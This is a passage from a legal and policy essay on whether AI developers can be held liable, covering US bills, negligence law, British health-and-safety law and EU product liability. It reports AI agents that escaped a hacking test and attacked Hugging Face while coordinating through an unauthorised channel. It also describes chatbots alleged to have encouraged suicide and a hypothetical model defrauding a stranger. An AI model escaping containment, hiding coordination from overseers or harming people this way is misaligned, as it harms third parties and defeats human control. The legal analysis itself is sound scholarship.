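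The bill had other weaknesses. It protected developers only from lawsuits over the worst disasters. If the virus had killed 99 people, seriously injured nobody else and done little property damage, the families could have sued for ordinary negligence, but with one more death they would have had to prove recklessness or intent. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor its model after release, but the bill expressly required the developer to follow the protocol only before release. A developer also did not have to produce new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

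A developer that had written a similar protocol could also qualify if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for these models, which would have brought in some outside scrutiny, or if it gave a federal agency access to its models for testing. The bill did not require the agency to find the models safe.

### OpenAI and Anthropic take opposite sides

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a notable change for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

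This is a reason to require safety plans, but not to give developers immunity for writing them. California already required large developers to publish and follow a framework, without giving them immunity.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of U.S. state and local government relations, said that good transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This slightly overstates the bill's protection, which did not extend to reckless developers or smaller disasters. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, an Illinois bill that would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable for certain serious harms to children.

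Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that OpenAI's position was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, an expert on AI liability at Drexel University, said that the law does not usually require people harmed by highly dangerous activities to prove intent or recklessness.

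OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly supported a different Illinois bill, SB 315, by the time California's Assembly committee discussed it in July. That bill became law with annual audits and a savings clause that preserves claims under other law. OpenAI had therefore accepted regulation that didn't protect it from lawsuits, though it could still ask for that protection elsewhere.

SB 3444 never received a committee vote. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

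### The best case for protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a more careful exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Governments would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and developers would choose whether to submit to one. The body would check that a developer met a "heightened standard of care", and a developer that passed would be protected from tort claims over its users' misuse of its models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, though he presents the views in the paper as his own.

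His argument starts with the speed of AI development. Developers change their models almost every week, and he expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. He thinks a single government regulator would probably adapt too slowly, while several private bodies could try different methods at the same time. These bodies would oversee a developer's whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally, so it could not escape oversight by changing how it built its models.

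Certification would also give developers more legal certainty. A developer cannot know in advance which safeguards a jury will think it should have used, and juries in two states may disagree. A certifier could tell the developer before release which safeguards it needs. The public would benefit as well if the certifier required more than the developer would otherwise have done.

Suppose the fear of lawsuits would lead a developer to block 80 out of every 100 attempts to use its model for fraud, and a certifier would make it block 95. Successful frauds would fall from 20 to 5. The five remaining victims could not sue the developer, but they could still sue the fraudster, and 15 other people would not be defrauded. That looks like a good exchange. But if the certifier required the developer to block only 80, the victims would lose their claims against the developer and nobody would be safer.

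Ball's proposal avoids some of the worst features of SB 813's first draft. It excludes self-driving cars, which he thinks existing law can handle, so the Judiciary Committee's example of the dead pedestrian would not arise. It also protects developers only from claims over users' misuse, so they would remain responsible for harm a model causes when no user has misused it. For example, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and a claim over that attack could go ahead even if OpenAI had been certified.

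Even with this limit, Ball's proposal would protect developers in many of the disasters that worry people most. If a terrorist used a model to help make a virus, or a criminal used one to shut down a hospital's computers, the victims would argue that the developer should have made this misuse harder. Ball's proposal would block that kind of claim.

### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

Ball wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee feared such a race was likely under SB 813, because certifiers that compete for business have a reason to lower their standards.

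Suppose one certifier charges $2 million and needs eight weeks to test a model, while another charges $1 million and needs two weeks. If both certificates give the same protection in court, most developers will choose the second. A few may pay for the stricter certificate to impress customers, but customers do not bear most of the risk of a catastrophe.

The government can punish a lenient certifier. SB 813's first draft allowed the attorney general to withdraw a certifier's approval if a product it certified caused significant harm. A certifier that could lose its whole business would have a strong reason to be careful about common harms such as fraud, because its mistakes would soon be visible. The threat would work less well for catastrophes, which are so rare that a lenient certifier might operate for years before one happened. If only a few bodies could do the work, as Fathom estimated,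 they would face less competition, but the attorney general might also hesitate to close one.

The final version of SB 813 reduces the incentive to choose a lenient auditor by treating an audit only as evidence. A claimant's lawyer can tell the jury, for example, that the auditor spent two weeks on a model that needed eight, so a developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to pay for a better audit. If certification were a complete defence, a lenient certificate would protect the developer as well as a strict one.

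### Could a court still find the whole industry careless?

A complete defence would also stop courts from finding that a whole trade has been too slow to adopt a precaution, as Judge Learned Hand did in the case of the tugs without radios. Suppose no developer's safety filter works well on requests in Swahili or Welsh, although it would be cheap to improve. Certifiers that base their standards on the best current practice may not require anything better. If someone then gets dangerous instructions by writing in Welsh, a court applying ordinary negligence law could decide that every developer should have fixed the filter, but it could not do so if certification were a complete defence.

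Ball could answer that a heightened standard should require more than the industry already does. Experts who examine models every month may also notice the weak filter before anyone uses it to cause harm, whereas Hand decided his case after the barges had sunk. This is a good reason to have certifiers who can demand improvements in advance, but courts can still decide afterwards whether the certifiers demanded enough.

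Developers would lose some certainty under that arrangement. How much this matters depends on the certifiers, and AI auditing has almost no track record. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations told legislators that the existing system of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". They were opposing a separate bill on auditors, but the lack of an established auditing system is also a strong reason not to let an auditor's decision block an injured person's claim.

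### Would federal law displace these claims?

Congress could settle the matter nationally by preempting state law, but members disagree about how much to preempt. Senators voted 99 to 1 against an earlier, broad proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Later proposals are narrower and treat injury claims differently.

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill in March 2026 that would make it easier to sue AI developers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), developers would face negligence and strict liability claims, and states could pass more protective laws. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflicted, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, so ordinary tort claims would probably survive.

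In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a larger House draft, the Great American AI Act. It would block, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would leave general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes in place, a list that does not include negligence. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills and moved the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

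The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 summarises these as obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It says states could still regulate areas such as consumer protection and the protection of minors.

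Whether an ordinary negligence claim would survive depends on how courts read the preemption clause and any exceptions to it. An injured person could argue that the duty of reasonable care is centuries old, so applying it to AI does not impose a new obligation. The developer could reply that a jury imposes a new obligation when it requires a particular filter for the first time. It could cite *Riegel v Medtronic*, in which the Supreme Court treated a duty under negligence law as a state "requirement" even though no legislature had written it. The injured person has the better argument because of the word "new" in the clause, but Congress could avoid years of litigation by adding a sentence that expressly preserves tort claims.

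The answer matters because the bill measures safety differently from negligence law. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits worth $50 billion and a catastrophic risk with an expected loss of $5 billion. A $1 million filter would halve the risk. The benefits outweigh the risk without the filter, so the definition alone would not require it. Under Hand's formula, the developer should install the filter because it costs $1 million and prevents $2.5 billion of expected loss.

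In September senators from both parties were discussing a bill that would combine a federal duty of care with preemption of state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and that the government could block the release of some unsafe models. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and states could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks. The negotiators had not published the bill's text. If only the commerce secretary could enforce the new duty, and the bill also displaced state negligence claims, people harmed by a developer's failure to take care would be left without compensation.

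Preemption has opponents in both parties. Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat proposed in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, and might proceed without Obernolte. Such a law would set a minimum standard. A state court that required more of a developer would be applying a stricter rule, so injured people could probably still sue for negligence. President Trump had suggested in September that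 he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, so the bill might not become law even if Congress passed it.

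## Do existing safety duties already apply to AI developers?

In the United States, negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to cause physical injury or property damage, though it protects people much less against financial loss and distress. In Britain, section 3 of the 1974 Act probably covers a developer that runs a dangerous AI service from London, but HSE concentrates on other dangers.

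### Section 3, element by element

Section 3(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to "conduct his undertaking" so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people he does not employ to risks to their health or safety. Suppose a company with researchers and computers in London runs a public chatbot that sometimes recommends a fatal dose of medicine.

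The company has staff, so it is an employer. But in a corporate group, the prosecutor would have to charge the right company, because a London subsidiary may only sell subscriptions while its Californian parent trains and runs the model.

An undertaking is a business, and it can include equipment that the business leaves for others to use. In *R v Mara* (1987), a cleaning company left its machines at a shop between visits and let the shop's staff use them. A faulty machine electrocuted a shop worker when no cleaners were there. The Court of Appeal held that the company's undertaking included making the machines available. A chatbot company is more closely involved than the cleaning company was, because it runs the model on computers it controls every time somebody asks a question. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download could argue more plausibly that its undertaking ended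 on publication.

It is harder to say whether the Act covers developers operating abroad. The Act extends to Great Britain, but section 3 does not specify where the undertaking or the people at risk must be. Unlike the developer in London, one that trains and runs its models in California could argue that it conducts its undertaking outside Britain, even if it has millions of British users. A prosecutor could answer that it provides the service, and creates the danger, in Britain.

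Section 3 protects anyone outside the workforce "who may be affected", so it can cover the chatbot's users and a stranger whom one of them attacks. But the risk must be to health or safety, so section 3 doesn't cover financial loss or damage to reputation. It probably covers mental health, since the Act defines personal injury to include impairment of a person's mental condition. In 2021 a court fined an NHS mental health trust in Essex £1.5 million under section 3 for failing to protect patients on its wards from the risk of suicide. A hospital has far more control over its patients than a chatbot company has over its users, so the case shows only that a risk of suicide can count as a risk to health or safety.

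The risk must also be real. Frontier developers would struggle to deny that the gravest risks are real, because their own frameworks set thresholds for them. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

If the prosecution proved that the London company had exposed people to a risk, section 40 would require the company to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. If a filter would cost £500,000 a year and prevent one death among British users each year, the cost would not be disproportionate, because HSE values preventing a death at about £2.26 million. The company's own limit for dangerous answers would make no difference. The company might reply that the filter would also block good medical answers and so cause deaths. That would be a proper reason to leave the filter out, but the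 company would have to produce the evidence.

Unlike someone suing for negligence, the prosecution would not need to show that a particular answer had killed anybody. This matters because causation can be very hard to prove with AI.

### Would HSE enforce it?

HSE said in a December 2025 statement on AI that the 1974 Act applies "regardless of the technology being used", because the Act sets goals and leaves employers to decide how to meet them. HSE describes its role mainly in terms of workplaces. It regulates AI that affects health and safety at work, and AI in the design and supply of machinery and other products for workplace use. Employers must assess the risks of such AI, including cyber attacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable.

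In a later version of the statement, HSE says it plans new guidance for 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. It is also studying whether people in major hazard industries think less carefully when AI helps them make safety decisions. HSE does not mention public chatbots or frontier developers, and its account of its AI work includes no prosecution of an AI developer.

HSE's enforcement policy helps explain why an AI developer might not expect an inspection. According to HSE's *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, the regulator gives high priority to protecting the public in areas such as construction, the nuclear industry and other major hazards, and generally gives less priority to section 3 elsewhere. It also tries not to duplicate other regulators' work. Before taking the lead, it considers which authority has the better powers, which knows more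 about the danger, and whether one of them already inspects the business.

Under HSE's *Priorities for enforcement of Section 3 of the HSWA 1974* (2003), HSE will generally consider investigating a probable breach outside its priorities if the risk is high or the interests of justice call for it. The interests of justice include those of injured and bereaved people.

One bad answer from a chatbot would probably not meet this test, particularly if Ofcom could act under the Online Safety Act. HSE would find it much harder to ignore a model that had contributed to several deaths. HSE's decision whether to prosecute matters because bereaved parents cannot sue for a breach of section 3, and in England and Wales only an inspector, the Director of Public Prosecutions or someone with the Director's consent can start a prosecution under the 1974 Act.

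### Is software an "article for use at work"?

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* covers firms that design, manufacture, import or supply an "article for use at work". Such a firm must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe when people at work use, clean or maintain it. The firm must test the article, give its customers adequate information, and update them if it learns of a serious risk. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks, and remove or minimise those risks so far as is reasonably practicable.

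Section 53, *General interpretation of Part I*, defines an article for use at work as plant "designed for use or operation (whether exclusively or not) by persons at work", or a component of such plant. Plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances.

The software that steers a warehouse robot fits fairly easily within section 6. Even if code alone is not an article, the robot is one, and dangerous software makes it dangerous. It is much less clear whether section 6 covers a chatbot that office workers open in a browser. "Equipment" could include software, and many chatbots are designed partly for work. But Parliament was writing in 1974 about things that people set, clean and dismantle, and courts are reluctant to extend the wording of a criminal offence. A general-purpose model that a robot maker later builds into a machine may not count as a component either, because the model's developer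 did not design it for that use.

Parts of section 6 would suit AI well if the section applied. A firm can rely on somebody else's tests only where that is reasonable. An importer cannot avoid responsibility by saying that a foreign company designed the article. A supplier can pass some of its design duty to a customer only if the customer undertakes in writing to take specified steps sufficient to make the article safe. A line in the terms of service telling users to check medical answers would rarely meet that condition.

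The duty to do research would be especially useful because, under negligence law, a firm that has learned little about a danger may become liable later than one that has studied it. Section 6 makes failing to do the necessary research a breach in itself, although the duty does not cover risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

### Why negligence covers more than product liability

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today.

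Many scholars would prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Some would apply product liability law, which mixes strict liability with rules close to negligence. But product liability applies only if someone sold or distributed a product, and Ramakrishnan points out that many AI accidents would not meet that condition. Negligence law can deal with three such cases: a thief steals a badly guarded model and uses it to kill people, a developer lends an unreleased model to an outside tester without discovering that a criminal works there, or a company loses control of a model it uses only internally.

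He also worries that strict liability would make developers withhold useful models. Suppose a model helps thousands of hospitals find weaknesses in their computers, but a few criminals use it to attack other hospitals. The developer earns only a small part of the benefit. If it had to pay for every attack, it might withdraw the model even though the model prevented far more attacks than it assisted. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care.

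This approach puts the burden on the injured person to prove what the developer should have done differently. Expert witnesses may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan observes that many of the leading independent testers once worked at frontier companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to their models.

He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", which would let a jury find a developer negligent from its chatbot's behaviour alone, for example if the chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide. American courts already allow a similar inference about some accidents that don't normally happen without negligence. The proposal seems sensible, and it would also reduce the value of a certificate. The developer could still show the jury its audit reports, but it could not end the case by pointing out that the child's family had no expert.

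### What a reasonable developer would do

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains how a court might judge the people who design, test and maintain a model. They would have to know what a reasonably prudent developer knows. Ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse, but they would not have to use new research results before these were well established.

However, developers may not agree on what is reasonable. Choi points out that NIST leaves risk thresholds to each company and acknowledges in its risk framework that nobody has agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risks. Companies may therefore disagree about how dangerous a model is and how much danger to accept.

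Choi suggests that courts might judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school of medicine is not negligent merely because most doctors disagree. Under this standard, AI experts would have to describe their industry's practices in court, and a developer could still be liable for doing something obviously unacceptable.

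Treating each frontier developer as its own school of thought would be a mistake. Medicine has thousands of practitioners, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and each writes its own thresholds. A company's framework could then become the standard of care for judging that same company. Judge Hand refused to let tug owners set the legal standard by their own custom, and frontier companies have not earned more deference. Choi's concern about disagreement is real, but a court can take that disagreement into account when it decides what was reasonable.

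### Lost money and emotional harm

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their money or their peace of mind. Ramakrishnan calls the gaps "remedial black holes".

He gives the example of a model whose user tells it to keep an online business profitable. The model defrauds a stranger to do so, and the developer had carelessly failed to test for this. The stranger has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so under the usual rule the developer owed them no duty. In the leading case, *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client. A lender relied on the report and lost money but could not recover from the accountants in negligence because it had no special relationship with them.

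Similarly, if a chatbot traumatises a child through sexual conversations, the developer may owe no duty under existing negligence law unless the emotional harm fits one of a few narrow exceptions. Courts cannot simply create a general duty to avoid causing distress, because it would cover too much. For example, when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users compared their grief to losing a friend, but few people would think they should all receive damages.

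Ramakrishnan would instead require developers to take reasonable care not to release models that act in ways that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did the same. This duty would cover the fraud and the sexual conversations, but not the withdrawal of GPT-4o.

He argues that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and should not be able to deny that they have a duty to do so. This would make voluntary commitments a source of legal duty. He concedes that the victim will rarely have relied on the promise, which the law normally requires, but replies that governments relied on it when they decided not to regulate. That reliance is rather indirect, and if courts accepted it, developers would have another reason to promise less.

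His comparison with employers is better. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded somebody else. The bank allegedly knew or should have known that he might do so. A developer is more closely connected to its model than a bank is to an employee, because the developer made the model. Even so, a court would have to extend the law to help the defrauded stranger.

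### Misuse, causation and free speech

A developer will often argue that somebody else caused the harm. The claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness and was not too remote a consequence of it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.

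If a criminal misused a developer's model, most courts would ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse. Warnings from AI experts would help the claimant show that it could, and so would developers' own statements that misuse is possible, including their published thresholds.

Courts have sometimes held a careless party responsible for another person's crime. In *United States v Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court decided that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from claims over shootings that were plainly foreseeable, because they thought such claims would be bad for society. States may disagree about AI in the same way.

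Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument if someone else has retrained its model and the model now behaves very differently. A developer might also argue that it owes no duty to distant victims it could not have foreseen when it released a free service to the public.

Internet companies often rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from many claims over what their users post. Choi doubts that it will protect AI developers, because the model, rather than the user, writes the answer. A company that only hosts chatbot output posted by a user has a stronger claim to that protection.

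Developers can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot he had used. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat them that way at that early stage, treated the chatbot as a product, and let the case continue. The decision is useful to other families, but it is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and no higher court reviewed it before Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones.

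### California removes one excuse

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's medication records and a patient receives the wrong drug. The developer cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defense. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the deletion did not cause the patient's injury, or that the hospital was partly to blame for switching off a safeguard. The patient still has to prove the rest of the claim in the usual way.

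AB 316 therefore removes the excuse that the agent acted by itself, but it does not create a duty. Choi had already thought this excuse weak, since a developer that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls is responsible for doing so. Developers can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, and in practice it may be hard to distinguish "nobody could have predicted what the agent did" from "the agent did it by itself". But a developer that uses the first argument has to explain why it could not have predicted the behaviour, which is what a court should examine.

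### Lawsuits over suicide and violence

Lawsuits by families have made negligence a practical concern for AI companies. Ramakrishnan lists seven filed against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Another, *First County Bank v OpenAI Foundation*, followed in December. The claimant alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a psychotic man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he then killed her. His mother was not the user, so the case tests whether OpenAI must take care to protect bystanders.

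*Raine v OpenAI* also concerns rules OpenAI wrote for itself. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued in August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They later also alleged that, before he died, OpenAI had relaxed the model's instructions on conversations about suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death and argues that he broke its terms of use.

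If the parents prove that OpenAI relaxed its instructions, the older instructions would be evidence against the company, but they would not set the legal standard of care, just as Wal-Mart's manual did not. The terms of use do not set it either, so OpenAI cannot decide how much care it owes teenagers by forbidding them to discuss suicide, especially if it could foresee that they would do so anyway.

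In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it judged that the account's activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. People affected by the shooting have brought claims against the company.

The claimants' hardest task may be to establish that OpenAI owed a duty. Choi explains that in American law, nobody normally has to prevent another person's crime unless they have a special relationship with someone involved or have made the danger worse. American cases do not bind courts in British Columbia, but Canadian courts are also cautious about imposing such duties. The claimants would have a stronger case if they could show that ChatGPT had made the attack more likely, and not only that OpenAI had read about it beforehand.

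If OpenAI did owe a duty, the court would ask what a reasonable company would have done with the same information, and OpenAI could not defeat the claim just by showing that it followed its own threshold for calling the police. OpenAI could fairly argue that it needs a threshold because many people write about violence without intending any, and reporting them all would violate their privacy and overwhelm the police. The court would still have to consider whether this threshold was in the right place and whether staff applied it sensibly to this account.

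### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when its AI agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel.

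OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such an accident. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar hypothetical accident and thought the company might be liable for inadequate precautions. In their example, researchers ask a model to create a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. A developer testing whether a model can break into computers has an obvious reason to worry that it will break into computers outside the test.

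The escape alone does not prove that OpenAI was careless, because reasonable precautions sometimes fail. A claimant would ask whether the isolation was strong enough for agents with those abilities, why nobody stopped them while they were exchanging so many messages, and what monitoring would have cost. Whether the models had reached the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework would not decide the matter, because a reasonable company might add safeguards sooner.

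Damage is the weakest part of a negligence claim. If the agents had destroyed equipment, Hugging Face could seek compensation for it. But if it only had to pay staff and consultants to investigate and secure its systems, a court may treat that cost as purely economic loss.

Ramakrishnan discusses almost exactly this problem. He imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database. No data is lost or damaged, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He concludes that existing tort law gives the company no remedy. He cites *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that Intel could not sue him for trespass to its computers because he had not damaged them or interfered with how they worked.

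Federal law prohibits hacking, but it would be hard to apply to a company that did not intend its AI agents to hack anyone. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that courts borrow from the hacking statute to create a new duty of care for developers. People whose personal data was stolen might have a better chance of recovering damages than the company hosting it, because some courts, Choi notes, have made an exception to the economic loss rule for data breaches.

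The California attorney general's nuisance lawsuit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on Hugging Face proving that it suffered the right kind of damage.

In Britain, section 3 would not normally apply to an attack that threatened only a company's data. If the same agents had broken into a hospital and put patients at risk, section 3 could apply even if staff restored the systems before anybody was hurt.

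### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still divided on whether it is one. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. The directive does not apply in Great Britain.

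An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, whether it can keep learning after release, and which product safety requirements apply to it, including those on cybersecurity.

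Several presumptions help the claimant. Suppose a family in Germany sues over a chatbot's advice about medicine. The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the court orders it to;
- the chatbot did not comply with a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

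The last of these is close to Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine. The court can also presume a defect if the family shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

The family would face the argument that information, rather than a product, caused the harm. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The European Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was not part of the physical paper. The new directive does not treat information as a product either, but software is a product. The family could therefore answer that the defect lies in the software that generated the advice. Courts will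 have to decide whether to accept that distinction.

Complying with safety law is a defence only if a legal requirement itself made the product defective. A developer that followed a harmonised standard under the AI Act could use this as evidence that its model was safe enough, but could still lose the case. A limit that the developer chose for itself has even less weight, because the test under the directive is how much safety the public is entitled to expect.

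A developer can also avoid liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so a developer does not benefit from having avoided studying its own model. Mrs Baker's employer, by contrast, did benefit from understanding less than Courtaulds.

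A developer that still controls its software after release generally cannot blame a defect on later events. It remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a hacker exploiting a weakness, also does not reduce the developer's liability to the injured person.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A traumatised child might therefore find it easier to claim in the EU than in an American negligence case. But only individuals can claim, and not for purely economic loss, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive. Nor could anyone hurt by a model that its developer had never put on the market or into service.

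## Could a general safety duty for frontier AI be made to work?

HSE could probably prosecute a London developer over a dangerous chatbot, but it has other priorities. An American can sue a careless developer only after being hurt. A legislature could fill these gaps with a safety duty written for frontier AI, and several legislators and campaigners have drafted one. The drafts differ mainly in what a court or regulator would have to find before holding a developer responsible.

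### Two American duties that did not survive

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have put the negligence standard into an AI statute. Choi, writing just before the veto, quotes the central passage, which required a developer's safety protocols to reflect its "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

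SB 1047 would have given the state a standard to compare a developer's promises with. Under SB 53, California's current law, a developer can promise safeguards only for a model that could run a whole virus project without a human, and it complies if it keeps that promise. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a reasonable developer would also have guarded against a model that helps a biology student with such a project.

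In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. This objection concerns the bill's scope rather than a duty of reasonable care.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Unlike a duty of care, which concerns the developer's conduct, this ban depended on the danger that remained after any precautions. A developer that had taken every known precaution might therefore still have had to keep its model off the market.

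The amended act that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 does not contain the ban. She had presented the rewrite as a common benchmark with California, whose law has no such prohibition. The amended act also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives the maximums in the pending bill as $10 million and $30 million.

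### Liability without fault

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that any American state could adopt. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, wants frontier AI developers to be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, however careful they were. The bill defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

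- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure; or
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

The deaths or injuries may come from one event or add up over 12 months. If a developer's chatbots caused 100 separate suicides in a year, the developer could be strictly liable for all of them.

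Suppose a biology graduate uses a model to make a virus that kills 150 people. The victims' families would have to prove that the model caused the deaths, but not that a reasonable developer would have added a filter. The developer's thresholds, certificates and audits would not help it avoid liability. Under SB 3444, as introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, the same families would have had to prove recklessness or intent if the developer had published and followed its safety documents. Both bills set special rules for disasters of roughly the same scale, but SB 3444 would have raised the burden of proof for victims, whereas the other bill lowers it.

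If several frontier developers contributed to the model, the families could recover the whole sum from any one of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let other people run it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. Businesses that only use or resell a model would be exempt from the bill, though not from other laws. The bill also preserves negligence and product liability claims.

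The Future of Life Institute gives its reasons in a summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even when done carefully. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model. The bill would void contracts that require those firms to cover a developer's liability under the act.

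The bill needs redrafting to clarify what counts as a "violation". The attorney general could seek up to $5 million for each one, with no cap where the harm involves critical infrastructure. But the strict liability section makes developers pay for harm without forbidding anything, so it is hard to say how a developer would violate it.

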